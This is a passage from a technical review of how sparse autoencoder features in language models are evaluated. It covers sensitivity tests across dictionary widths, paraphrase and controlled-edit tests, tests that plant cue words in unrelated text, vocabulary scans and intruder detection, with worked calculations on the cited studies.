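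L0 had a smaller effect than dictionary width. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features per token had slightly higher sensitivity. They write that "sensitivity increases as sparsity increases", but they use "sparsity" to mean L0, so higher values mean the SAE is less sparse. Averages at the same width differed by only about 0.02, compared with a gap of about 0.07 between the narrowest and widest dictionaries. The direction of the effect may depend on the type of SAE and the test. Huang and colleagues, who used paraphrases, found that allowing more active features made the rare features of TopK SAEs less sensitive.

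Width may matter because a wider dictionary divides the same material more finely. Where a small dictionary has one feature for software resources, a large one might have separate features for memory, image files and web folders. Each would respond to a narrower range of text, so a text that resembled its examples could more easily fall just outside that range. But the width result might also come from how Tian and colleagues chose and tested the features, and they checked some of these possibilities.

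### Frequency does not explain the decline

Wide dictionaries might contain a larger share of rare features, and rare features might be less sensitive at any width. Suppose common features had a sensitivity of 0.95 and rare ones 0.80 in every dictionary. If 80% of the features in the narrow dictionary were common, its average would be 0.92. If only 40% were common in the wide one, its average would be 0.86. The difference of 0.06 is nearly the observed gap, but width would have caused it only by changing the mix of common and rare features.

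To test this, Tian and colleagues weighted the features so that every SAE had the same effective distribution of frequencies. In the invented example, weighting both dictionaries to 60% common and 40% rare features would give each an average of 0.89 and eliminate the gap. In the real data, the gap remained, as did the effect of L0.

The reweighting also controls for chance activations, which are more likely for frequent features and could have favoured narrow dictionaries. After reweighting, features at all widths are active about equally often. However, reweighting can't include features that were too rare to enter the study, so how width affects the rarest ones remains unknown.

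### The context filter could still matter

The filters also removed very different shares of features at different widths. The table gives averages per SAE. The second column counts features before the context filter, which removes features that need a longer context.

| Width | Features before the filter | Features after it | Share removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51.0% |
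| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 78.8% |

The numbers before the context filter hardly change with dictionary width, so nearly all the difference in selection comes from that filter. Frequency reweighting doesn't correct for this. The comparison covers only the features that work with ten tokens of context, which make up half of a narrow dictionary and a fifth of a wide one.

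At first sight, this strengthens the result. The filter should remove unreliable features, and it removed more features from the wide dictionaries, yet they still scored lower. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the features that passed average 0.93 in the narrow dictionary and 0.86 in the wide one, and that the features removed from the narrow dictionary would average 0.80 if they had enough context. The narrow dictionary as a whole would then average about 0.86. For the wide dictionary to match it, its removed features would also have to average about 0.86, making them more sensitive than those removed from the narrow one. That could be true, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

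The features that passed the filter are a bigger worry. The steady rise in the share removed suggests that features in wide dictionaries depend more on context, and this is probably true of those that passed too. A feature that needs eight earlier tokens would pass, because its shortened examples contain ten. It could then fail on a generated text only because the target came too early. Roughly 30% of the texts have five or fewer tokens before the target, too few for this feature.

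For this to explain the whole gap of 0.07, those texts would have to fail about 23 percentage points (0.07/0.30) more often in the wide dictionaries than in the narrow ones. That seems like a lot, but a smaller difference could easily explain part of the gap. Tian and colleagues could check by recalculating the averages from texts with at least ten tokens before the target.

Tian and colleagues found the decline with width at every cut-off they tried for the context filter, so the choice of 90% doesn't explain it. But changing the cut-off can't remove the problem. A looser one lets in features that fail for lack of context, and wide dictionaries have more of these. A stricter one leaves an even smaller and more unusual part of each wide dictionary. Using longer examples and generated texts would be a better remedy, because the filter would have less to remove. Tian and colleagues suggest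 longer snippets as future work.

The generating model may also bias the comparison. If features in wide dictionaries are more specific, the patterns in their examples are finer, and GPT-4.1-mini may miss them more often. Its texts would then be slightly wrong more often for wide dictionaries, lowering their scores even if the features responded exactly as they should. Separate human ratings for narrow and wide dictionaries would help detect this bias, although annotators might overlook the same fine distinctions as the model.

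### Seven types of SAE

The Gemma Scope results come from one type of SAE on one model. To see whether they generalise, Tian and colleagues also scored the 112 SAEs from the SAEBench collection. These cover seven types and widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and were trained on Gemma-2-2b and Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. For the width comparison, they chose the SAEs with an L0 closest to 80.

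Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity for all seven SAE types. The effect of L0 was noisier but generally in the same direction as before. Plain ReLU SAEs did worst on Gemma-2-2b and were among the worst on Pythia-160M. Tian and colleagues don't rank the other types, because the differences between them were too small compared with the noise.

Pythia-160M also provides some evidence that the context filter isn't responsible for the decline. There, the filter removed 21% of features at a width of 4,000, 58% at 16,000 and an average of about 35% at 65,000. If sensitivity fell at both steps, it fell once while the share removed was rising and once while it was falling. (The last percentage averages over SAEs with different L0s, so the comparison is only approximate.)

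Most surprisingly, the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs fell as their dictionaries grew, although this type is designed to cope with large dictionaries. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest has room for only a few broad features, and the later ones can add more specific features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these SAEs show much less absorption and splitting of features on SAEBench than other types do, and their performance there improves or stays stable as the dictionary grows.

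These findings are compatible. An average over features weights every feature equally, and a wider Matryoshka SAE gains most of its extra features in the outer, more specific part. The broad features could remain just as sensitive while a growing number of narrow ones lowered the average. Scoring each nested part separately would show whether this happens.

### A misleading column of averages

A table in the paper's appendix lists the exact "average sensitivity" of each of the seven types before and after the context filter. The odd average of 0.983 for the SAEBench collection comes from this table, whose figures are probably activation rates on shortened examples rather than scores from the generated-text test.

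The figures after filtering conflict with the main results in several ways:

- Plain ReLU SAEs did worst on Gemma-2-2b according to the text, but in the table they have the second-highest average of the seven types at a width of 65,000.
- JumpReLU SAEs of that width on Gemma-2-2b average 0.979 in the table, while the Gemma Scope SAEs of the same type and width scored 0.92 to 0.94.
- On Gemma-2-2b, the averages are 0.984 at a width of 4,000, 0.982 at 16,000 and between 0.978 and 0.986 at 65,000, so the decline with width is almost invisible.

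Activation rates on shortened examples would explain these results, because the filter keeps only features with high rates. If so, the low figure of 0.776 for Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2b before filtering would mean that many of their features need a longer context, rather than that they are the least sensitive type. The table is still useful for seeing how many features the filter removed, but not for comparing the sensitivity of different SAEs.

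### Later work

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the width comparison with texts written from activating examples. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the measure as related work. Huang and colleagues ran paraphrase tests on Gemma-2-9b and found that the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.672 at a width of about 16,000 to 0.647 at about 65,000, with the number of active features fixed. This decline is in the same direction as Tian and colleagues' result, but in a full set of comparisons on GPT-2, width had a small effect that varied in direction.

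The comparison by De Schamphelaere and colleagues comes closest to an independent use of the original method. Its success rate for a single text was 83.1%, a little below the averages for Gemma Scope. It studied a much larger model and used a different generating model and a different selection of features. The result shows that another laboratory's set-up can produce similar scores. It can't confirm the effect of width, because the comparison covers only one dictionary, with a width of about 131,000.

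De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested a dictionary of about 2 million features on the same layer, using their trained generator, which sees a feature's direction but no examples. For the smaller dictionary, at least one of eight generated texts activated the feature in 88.9% of cases. For the larger one, the figure was 17.8% in the rarest quarter of features and 79.0% in the most common quarter, even though the generator had trained on other directions from that dictionary. They suggest that the larger dictionary's features are narrower, but note that their experiment doesn't test this explanation. These rates measure how easily the generator can find a text that activates a feature, so they could be low even if the larger dictionary's features were active on every text that resembled their examples.

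## Paraphrases, controlled edits and counterexamples

A tester can also change an existing text in a known way and check how the feature responds. If the feature was active before the change and is inactive after it, the change must be responsible, whereas a feature could fail to activate on a newly written text for many reasons. But the tester still has to decide which changes should leave the feature active.

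### What should stay the same

The answer depends on the kind of feature. Take the sentence "The police had closed the bridge", and three features that are active on it. One responds to the word "bridge", one to the grammatical pattern of "had" plus a participle, and one to road closures. This is how each should respond to other sentences:

| Sentence | Word "bridge" | "Had" plus participle | Road closures |
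|---|---|---|---|
| The police had closed the bridge. | active | active | active |
| Officers shut the crossing. | off | off | active |
| The children had eaten the cake. | off | active | off |
| She plays bridge with her aunt. | active | off | off |

All three features work perfectly here, but a test that used only the paraphrase, "Officers shut the crossing", would count the word feature and the grammar feature as failures.

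Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a control must preserve whatever is held constant in the claim about a feature. A feature for a word may stop responding when that word is replaced, but a feature for a grammatical contrast should still track the contrast when the words change.

This is awkward for a test without a description, because the tester has no claim to start from. The tester can get around this by using several kinds of edit. Each column of the table is different, so the pattern of responses shows what kind of feature is being tested, which no single edit could do.

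### Rewording a text

Huang and colleagues kept the meaning of a text fixed and changed its wording and sentence structure. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, asking for the same meaning and a similar length. After checking by hand that the meaning had survived, they kept 295 of the 300 pairs. About half of these served for evaluation. The sensitivity of feature $i$ is

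$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big],$$

the chance that the feature is active on a paraphrase $x'$, averaged over the texts $x$ on which it was active.

Most tests count a feature as active if it activates on any token. In this test, Huang and colleagues average the model's activation vectors over the whole text, up to 64 tokens, and give the SAE that average. A feature that activates strongly on only one word could therefore be counted as inactive.

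Their main experiments used TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In an SAE with 12,288 features, of which up to 128 can be active at once, common features (active at least half the time) had a sensitivity of 0.956, and rare features (active between 0.5% and 5% of the time) had a sensitivity of 0.585. On a larger set of 1,712 pairs, the same SAE's rare features scored only 0.467, so the choice of texts alone can change the score by about 0.12.

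Common features would be active on most texts anyway. As a control for the rare ones, Huang and colleagues also measured how often a feature active on one text was active on a paraphrase of a different text. Rare features were active on 69.0% of true paraphrases and 45.2% of mismatched ones.

The second figure is surprisingly high for features that are supposed to be active at most 5% of the time. This is probably because their frequency was estimated from the activation vectors of individual tokens, while the paraphrase test uses averages over whole texts. A feature that is active on few tokens may still be active in many of these averages.

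About two-thirds of the retention would have occurred with an unrelated text. Retention with mismatched paraphrases was 54.8 points below the maximum, and true paraphrases closed 23.8 points of that gap, or 43%. The same control would help in interpreting the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model whose rare features scored between 0.93 and 0.99. Features could score that high either because they follow meaning very well or because they are active on nearly everything.

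### Why a fixed budget drops features

One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows a TopK feature losing its place to competitors. GPT-4o reworded the sentence "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". The feature ranked 128th on the original, the last place in a budget of 128, and 155th on the paraphrase. (The example shows only the loss of a place. Huang and colleagues warn that the features in their examples often had no positive score on the original, so they weren't active in the first place.)

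If this is the mechanism, features that score barely above the cut-off should drop out most often. Huang and colleagues sorted about 38,000 cases of an active feature into eight equal groups by how far its score lay above the cut-off. Under paraphrase, the feature dropped out in 94.1% of cases in the group closest to the cut-off and 0.6% in the farthest group.

A larger budget might be expected to help, since it has room for more features. It did the opposite. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three budgets and three widths, and averaged the sensitivity of rare features:

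| Budget | Sensitivity | Width | Sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 0.645 | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.591 | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.497 | 12,288 | 0.570 |

They attribute this to scores being closer together further down the ranking. The last feature selected scored less than 0.01 above the next one on 10% of texts at a budget of 32, and on 54% at a budget of 128. When scores are that close, a slight rewording can change their order.

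The definition of sensitivity probably contributes as well. Imagine a feature that ranks 20th on one text and 100th on another, and falls to 25th and 140th on their paraphrases. With a budget of 32, only the first text counts, and the feature's sensitivity is 1. With a budget of 128, both texts count, and its sensitivity is 0.5, even though its scores are the same. A larger budget brings more weak activations into the average. (The real SAEs were trained separately for each budget, so their features aren't identical and this can't be the exact account.)

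Weak activations are also fragile in SAEs without a fixed budget. Huang and colleagues ran their test on a Gemma Scope SAE, in which each feature has its own threshold. The drop-out rate was 61.8% for activations closest to the threshold, 1.5% for those farthest above it, and about 24% over all 9,174 cases. A paraphrase test that started only from a feature's strongest examples would therefore find far fewer drop-outs than one that started from every text on which the feature is active.

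Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a training penalty when features active on a text fall towards or below their closest competitors on a paraphrase. On the larger collection, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555. But the mismatch control suggests that much of this gain did not come from better tracking of meaning. Retention on true paraphrases rose by 6.5 points, to 75.5%, and activity on mismatched ones rose nearly as much, by 5.5 points, to 50.7%. They report that false positives on unrelated text stayed low, which is hard to reconcile with the activity on mismatched paraphrases.

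### Adding an adjective

A paraphrase changes many things at once. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) made a much smaller change by adding up to five adjectives before a noun in the sentence "This is a ___", so that "shovel" might become "yellow shovel". They did this for 200 nouns, with hand-picked adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition, and recorded which features were active on the noun.

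When a noun was given adjectives, as in "yellow shovel", typically between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun became inactive. The loss grew with each adjective, and often towards the later layers of the model. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if features stood for separate properties, the noun should have kept its old features and perhaps gained some for "yellow".

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features active, so any new feature the adjective activates must replace an old one. If that number is 50 and the adjective activates ten new features, ten old ones drop out, a loss of 20%. However, Bolik and colleagues saw broadly the same trends across types of SAE, so the fixed number can't be the whole explanation. Feature absorption doesn't seem to be either, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, behaved much like the others.

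Some of the missing features had been active earlier in the computation. Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the model's earlier layers and found that, in the middle of the network, about 60% of the lost features had been active in a previous layer. Of these, around 80% had a value close to zero on the noun at the layer where they were lost, and few had a strongly negative one. So the adjective seems mostly to have let these features lapse, without actively suppressing them. (An SAE trained on one layer may not read another layer correctly, so the 60% is approximate.)

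It is less clear that the lost features should have stayed active. Adding an adjective also moves the noun to a later position, where it no longer comes directly after "a". A feature that responds to nouns directly after an article should then switch off. It would help to know how many features disappear when the added word has almost no meaning, as in "This is a certain shovel". If the loss were still 30%, say, most of the effect would have little to do with the adjective's meaning.

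In a separate experiment, Bolik and colleagues tested whether the members of a category that people rate as more typical share more active features with the category's name, for example whether "robin" shares more with "bird" than "penguin" does. For most categories, the correlation between the human ranking and the ranking by shared features was close to zero. The model's activation vectors, compared directly, are also known to match typicality ratings poorly, so the SAE may be reflecting the model here.

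Together, these results show that the number of features that change is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* provides some further evidence. In its experiments, altering the context or the wrapper around a prompt changed the set of active features more than two kinds of local edit did. A tester who edits a text should therefore compare a feature's response with how many features such edits usually switch on or off. If adding an adjective switches off 40% of active features, the fact that one particular feature switches off is weak evidence about what it represents.

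### Planting words in unrelated text

Edits can also add a suspected trigger to a text that should leave the feature inactive. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such edits in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to test features that appear to respond to reasoning. Researchers often find these features by comparing activity on worked solutions with activity on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so the comparison could easily pick out a feature that responds only to the word "wait".

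Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They put three tokens at the beginning, scattered them through the text or used them to replace existing words. They also inserted sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens with the words that usually come before them.

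Ma and colleagues measured the effect as Cohen's $d$, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features showed at least a small effect ($d \ge 0.2$). That range is probably a little too high, because they classified each feature by its strongest response to any of the insertion methods, which gave it several chances to pass the threshold by luck. Across the 14 main configurations, 23% to 66% of the features still showed a large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) from a few words in a text without any reasoning.

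These features may be mislabeled rather than defective. For example, a feature for the word "wait" should be active on "Please wait here", and the mistake is calling it a reasoning feature.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect an SAE to prefer such cues. In their simplified model, reasoning text produces a cue of strength $a$ in one direction, plus a component of overall size $b$ that varies from text to text and spreads evenly over many other directions. If all the directions are at right angles, minimising the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total activity turns each value $x$ into

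$$z = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

Every value shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and values smaller than that become zero. If the cue and the rest of the reasoning start out equally large ($a = b = 1$), with 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength. The rest of the reasoning has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so the SAE keeps on average about 1% of its squared size. Real SAEs learn their directions, which aren't at right angles, so this example gives a reason to suspect the problem but doesn't prove that it occurs.

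### Searching for counterexamples

Some features didn't respond to planted words. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of these by having Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, look for counterexamples. The model saw the feature's strongest tokens and examples, and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- texts without reasoning that contained the proposed pattern, which counted as counterexamples if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts;
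- paraphrases of the strongest reasoning texts, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three of each. It then classified each feature using all the evidence. It judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature, and classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else. Many of these responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

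The two kinds of counterexample give stronger evidence together. A feature that a paraphrase switches off may only be sensitive to wording. But if a text with no reasoning also switches it on, and the two texts differ in exactly the way the hypothesis predicts, a much better explanation is that the feature responds to a cue rather than to reasoning.

A search for counterexamples doesn't measure sensitivity, because it can show that failures exist but not how common they are. Suppose a feature stays active on 90% of paraphrases, a rate most researchers would consider good. If Gemini wrote 30 independent paraphrases, it would still find at least three failures about 59% of the time. Its chances would be higher in practice because it also learns from earlier attempts. The result of 0 out of 248 is therefore strong evidence that none of the features responds to all forms of reasoning and nothing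 else, but weaker evidence that none would be useful as an imperfect detector.

Running the same search on features whose meaning is already clear, such as one for Arabic script, would show how strict the test is. If those features also failed, the standard would be too high for any real feature to meet. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and note that many features together could represent reasoning.

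### Keeping the reasoning and removing the cues

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, measured rates instead of searching for failures. They tested whether SAEs would depend less on cue words if they encoded the average activation of a passage, or chunk, rather than single tokens. The test covered five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information).

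For each kind, they selected one feature per SAE and set a cut-off so that it was active on at most 5% of ordinary documents. They had DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, rewrite 100 held-out passages in two ways. One version kept the reasoning and general topic but removed the cue words, so someone might turn back from a blocked road without the passage using the word "wait". The other kept the cue words and setting but removed the reasoning, so someone might wait by an entrance without changing any plan.

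On the backtracking passages without cues, the feature from the Mean-Chunk SAE, which reconstructs a chunk's average activation, was active 66% of the time, while the features from two token-level SAEs were active less than 5%. With 100 passages, sampling error is about ten points either way, which is too small to explain the difference on these texts.

However, the comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues chose the cue words partly by looking at which tokens activated the token-level features. They removed these words from the passages with reasoning and added them to the passages without it, but did not do the same for words that might activate the chunk-level features. The test therefore shows that the Mean-Chunk feature doesn't need these cue words, but it could still rely on others.

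Wang and colleagues' combined score is the average of the percentage of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the percentage of cue-only passages that it correctly ignores. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and ignore every cue-only one. The two token-level SAEs did worse than this, scoring 46.6% and 25.9% over the five kinds of reasoning. That makes sense if their features' triggers appear in the cue-only passages and not in the cue-free ones. Three versions of an SAE that combined chunk reconstruction with predicting a neighbouring passage scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

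Wang and colleagues checked whether the scoring method favoured chunks. When they averaged the token-level features over chunks too and set new cut-offs, one of the two SAEs detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages and ignored 24 points more of the passages with only cue words. Some of a token-level feature's apparent behaviour therefore comes from how the tester combines its values. But this check doesn't address the choice of cue words. A fairer test would find the words that matter most to each SAE's feature, perhaps by deleting words one at a time, and build a separate set of controls for each feature.

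Rewriting a whole passage also changes more than the cues. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured such side effects by having Gemini rewrite documents to remove one chosen feature, then recording how far that feature's activation fell and how much all the other active features changed. If the other features changed almost as much, the result would be hard to attribute to the intended edit. The same measurement would be useful for the cue-free passages.

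These experiments need more prior knowledge than the paraphrase and adjective tests. Ma and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, started with a named concept and texts that did or didn't contain it, whereas Huang and colleagues needed only texts on which a feature was active.

### Trying every token

All the edits so far depend on someone choosing what to change. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic method, used by an automated agent for interpreting features. The agent keeps a short context fixed and tries every token in the model's vocabulary. In the simplest case, each text is the standard opening marker followed by a single token, which makes 255,994 texts for Gemma-2-2b. One run of the model over these texts can provide values for all features, and the agent can then change the context and scan again.

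Liu and colleagues compared the results with the examples stored on Neuronpedia, a website that shows activating examples for public SAEs. One feature had 45 stored examples, mostly of the English word "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activated it, none of which appeared in those examples. The strongest included "InThe" and the Italian words "nei", "nella" and "nel", which all mean "in the". Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew also activated it. Someone who had read only the stored examples would probably have thought the feature was about "the".

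For another feature, the stored examples left out "endforeach", a keyword in the programming language PHP. The agent scanned the vocabulary in six different short contexts, and "endforeach" came first in five of them and second in the other. (The keyword may still occur in the corpus. Neuronpedia keeps only a small selection of passages, so the scan corrected a gap in the selection and not necessarily one in the corpus.)

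In a third case, none of the 255,994 tokens activated the feature in the first scan. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to something good that follows "despite". Only the context changed between the two scans, so the experiment shows that the feature depends on context.

A scan shows which tokens are enough to activate a feature in a given context. It doesn't provide a sensitivity score, because nobody expects a feature to be active on all 255,994 tokens, and the list of hits doesn't show how often those tokens occur in ordinary text. The inputs are also unusual. A language model rarely processes a text that consists only of "nella", and may process it differently from the same word in a sentence.

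The method works best for features that respond to words and short phrases. Even trying every pair of tokens would take about 65 billion texts, so the agent has to guess which contexts are worth scanning. It made further scans for only five of the 100 features in the main experiment. For a feature that depends on several sentences, such as one for backtracking, a real passage is a much better starting point.

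## Telling activating texts from others by example alone

Generated texts, paraphrases and edits test how a feature responds to new text. Researchers can also test how well a judge, either a person or a language model, understands the feature. The judge sees examples of texts that activate the feature and has to tell other such texts from texts that don't. Nobody writes a description. If the judge succeeds, the feature's activations form a recognisable pattern, though the feature may still be inactive on many texts that fit it.

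### Finding the intruder

Intruder detection goes back to 2009, when Jonathan Chang and colleagues evaluated topic models, which group words by subject, by asking people to pick the word that didn't belong in a group. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses passages instead of words. The judge sees five 32-token passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. A judge who guesses at random finds the intruder 20% of the time.

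If a feature responds to musical instruments, four passages might mention a cello, a drum kit, a church organ and a trumpet lesson, while the intruder is about a planning application. In the four passages, angle brackets mark the tokens on which the feature is active. In the intruder, they mark about as many tokens, chosen at random, so the judge can't pick it out by a lack of marks.

Paulo and Belrose sort a feature's activating examples by strength into ten equal groups, or deciles, and take all four examples in a trial from the same decile. The feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles. Weak activations therefore count for much more than in the test by Tian and colleagues, which uses mostly strong examples. If a feature activates strongly on 100 tokens and weakly on 900, nine of the ten deciles contain only weak activations.

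### How well people and models do

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small open language model. They shuffled the order of the features to limit what they could learn about each feature from earlier trials. Their average accuracy was 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

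Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If a judge recognises the intruder in a share $r$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is $r + (1-r)/5$. The overall accuracy of 64% then implies that the judges recognised the intruder in 55% of trials, and the 78% accuracy for strong activations implies that they recognised it in about 73%.

Language models took the same test. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the human scores.

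| Model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged only 27% accuracy, not much better than guessing. A researcher who used it as the only judge would conclude that most features were meaningless, so a low score can be due to a weak judge.

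People mostly scored higher than the language models. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But the models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and a more capable model could well find patterns that people miss. Its scores would then no longer measure whether a person can interpret the feature.

The human scores are also noisy. Each feature got 10 to 20 human trials, so a score of 64% has a standard error of about 12 points. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, which is surprisingly high for only three to five trials per feature, unless both people saw the same passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, a difference that better reflects how uncertain all these figures are.

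Researchers who want to count interpretable features also have to choose a cut-off. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder detection to a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and counts a feature as interpretable if the judge's accuracy is at least 50%. Of the 141 features tested, 61 meet a weaker standard, accuracy significantly above chance. The typical feature had 42 trials, and 14 correct answers (33%) are enough for significance. A judge with that accuracy is wrong two times in three, so the stricter cut-off seems sensible.

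### Recognisable features can still miss most texts

Intruder detection can hardly distinguish the two features compared in the first section. Both have a precision of 0.8, although one misses 60 of 100 relevant passages and the other misses none.

Suppose a perfect judge knows the concept and the irrelevant passages look like any other text. The judge always finds the intruder if all four examples are relevant, but if one is irrelevant, two passages look out of place and the judge has to guess between them.

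| Irrelevant examples among the four | Probability | Judge's accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 1/5 |

The expected accuracy is about 67% for both features. The 60 passages that the first feature misses can affect its score only if they are chosen as intruders, and they make up 0.6% of the passages on which it is inactive. So the score depends on precision and hardly on sensitivity.

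By this calculation, a feature with a perfectly clear pattern and one exception in five would score about the same as the human average of 64%. That average therefore needn't mean that the typical feature has a vague pattern. Precision tends to rise with activation strength, as it did for the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues. This probably explains part of the higher accuracy on strong activations.

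Intruder detection can flag a feature that is active on nearly everything, while generated texts can't. Such a feature gets a perfect sensitivity score, but its examples have nothing in common, so a judge would find the intruder only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore useful for checking the features that Tian and colleagues found to be sensitive but hard to predict from a description. High accuracy would suggest that the description is bad, while accuracy near 20% would suggest that the feature has no clear pattern.

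### When the intruder activates the feature too

Because all four examples come from the same decile, a feature can do well even if it responds to different things at different strengths. The feature that responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to other uses of the word "shuttle" might have a recognisable pattern within every decile, even though that pattern changes between deciles.

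To look for such changes, Paulo and Belrose ran a version in which all five passages activate the feature and the intruder comes from a different decile. If a feature is either on or off and has one meaning, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and accuracy should stay near 20%. If the feature measures a degree, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. Accuracy also shouldn't depend on whether the intruder activates the feature more or less strongly than the other passages.

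Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 features. It identified the intruder 51% of the time when the other four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder came from the weakest. When the four passages were weak, it essentially never did better than chance, and if the intruder was strong, its accuracy fell to around 13%, clearly worse than chance.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both purely on-or-off and limited to one meaning. This is likely, but an average accuracy of 51% doesn't prove it. Llama would average 51% if it always found the intruder for 39% of the features and guessed for the rest. If it was right 80% of the time on features whose content changes with strength, and guessed for the rest, those features would make up 52% of the total. Llama's accuracy on each feature would settle the question.

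They also see no clear evidence of features that measure a degree, partly because the results are so lopsided. But the lopsidedness may come from the judge. For example, a judge might see four weak "shuttle" passages, about an airport bus, a loom, badminton and a diplomat, and a strong one about the Space Shuttle. The Space Shuttle passage would not stand out in such a mixed group. A judge who looks for the passage that fits least well will also tend to pass over the clearest example, which could push accuracy below 20% even for a feature that measured a degree perfectly.

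The 51% figure shows that activation strength is often related to what a text is about. Most sensitivity tests ignore strength, so they may count a new text as a success even if it barely activates the feature and resembles only its weak examples, which can be about a different subject from the strong ones.

### Replacing the judge with an embedding model

Using a large language model as a judge takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and Belrose also tried a small embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector. Passages that the model treats as similar get vectors pointing in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. If a feature has a recognisable pattern, the vectors for its activating examples should lie close together.

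Example embedding scoring starts with $N$ activating examples $e_i^+$ and $N$ non-activating ones $e_i^-$. It then takes one more passage of each kind, the queries $q^+$ and $q^-$, and computes how much closer each query is to its own group than to the other:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\cos(q^-, e_i^-) - \cos(q^-, e_i^+)\big].$$

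Suppose there are two examples of each kind, and the activating query has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the activating examples and 0.3 and 0.1 to the non-activating ones. Then $\Delta_+ = (1.4 - 0.4)/2 = 0.5$. If the non-activating query has similarities of 0.4 and 0.2 to the non-activating examples and 0.3 and 0.1 to the activating ones, then $\Delta_- = (0.6 - 0.4)/2 = 0.1$.

Flipping the sign of $\Delta_-$ puts both queries on one scale. The activating query then leans towards the activating examples by 0.5 and the non-activating one by −0.1, so the two are in the right order. The feature's score is the AUC over many such draws, which is the share of pairs in the right order. Random non-activating passages have little in common, so $\Delta_-$ will usually be close to zero, and most of the signal comes from $\Delta_+$.

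Embedding models didn't do well at this without further training. In the July 2025 preprint of the paper, Paulo and Belrose used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model with 22 million parameters, whose scores correlated with human intruder scores at 0.48. They suspected that such a model can't process the marks around the active tokens properly, so it compares whole passages rather than the words that matter.

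The 2026 version used a larger model, stella_en_400M_v5, fine-tuned on about 300 features from a different language model, Pythia-160M. The fine-tuning raised the similarity between activating passages of the same feature. The table shows how the model's scores correlated with those of other tests before and after fine-tuning.

| Other test | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intruder detection by people | 0.42 | 0.78 |
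| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.46 | 0.77 |
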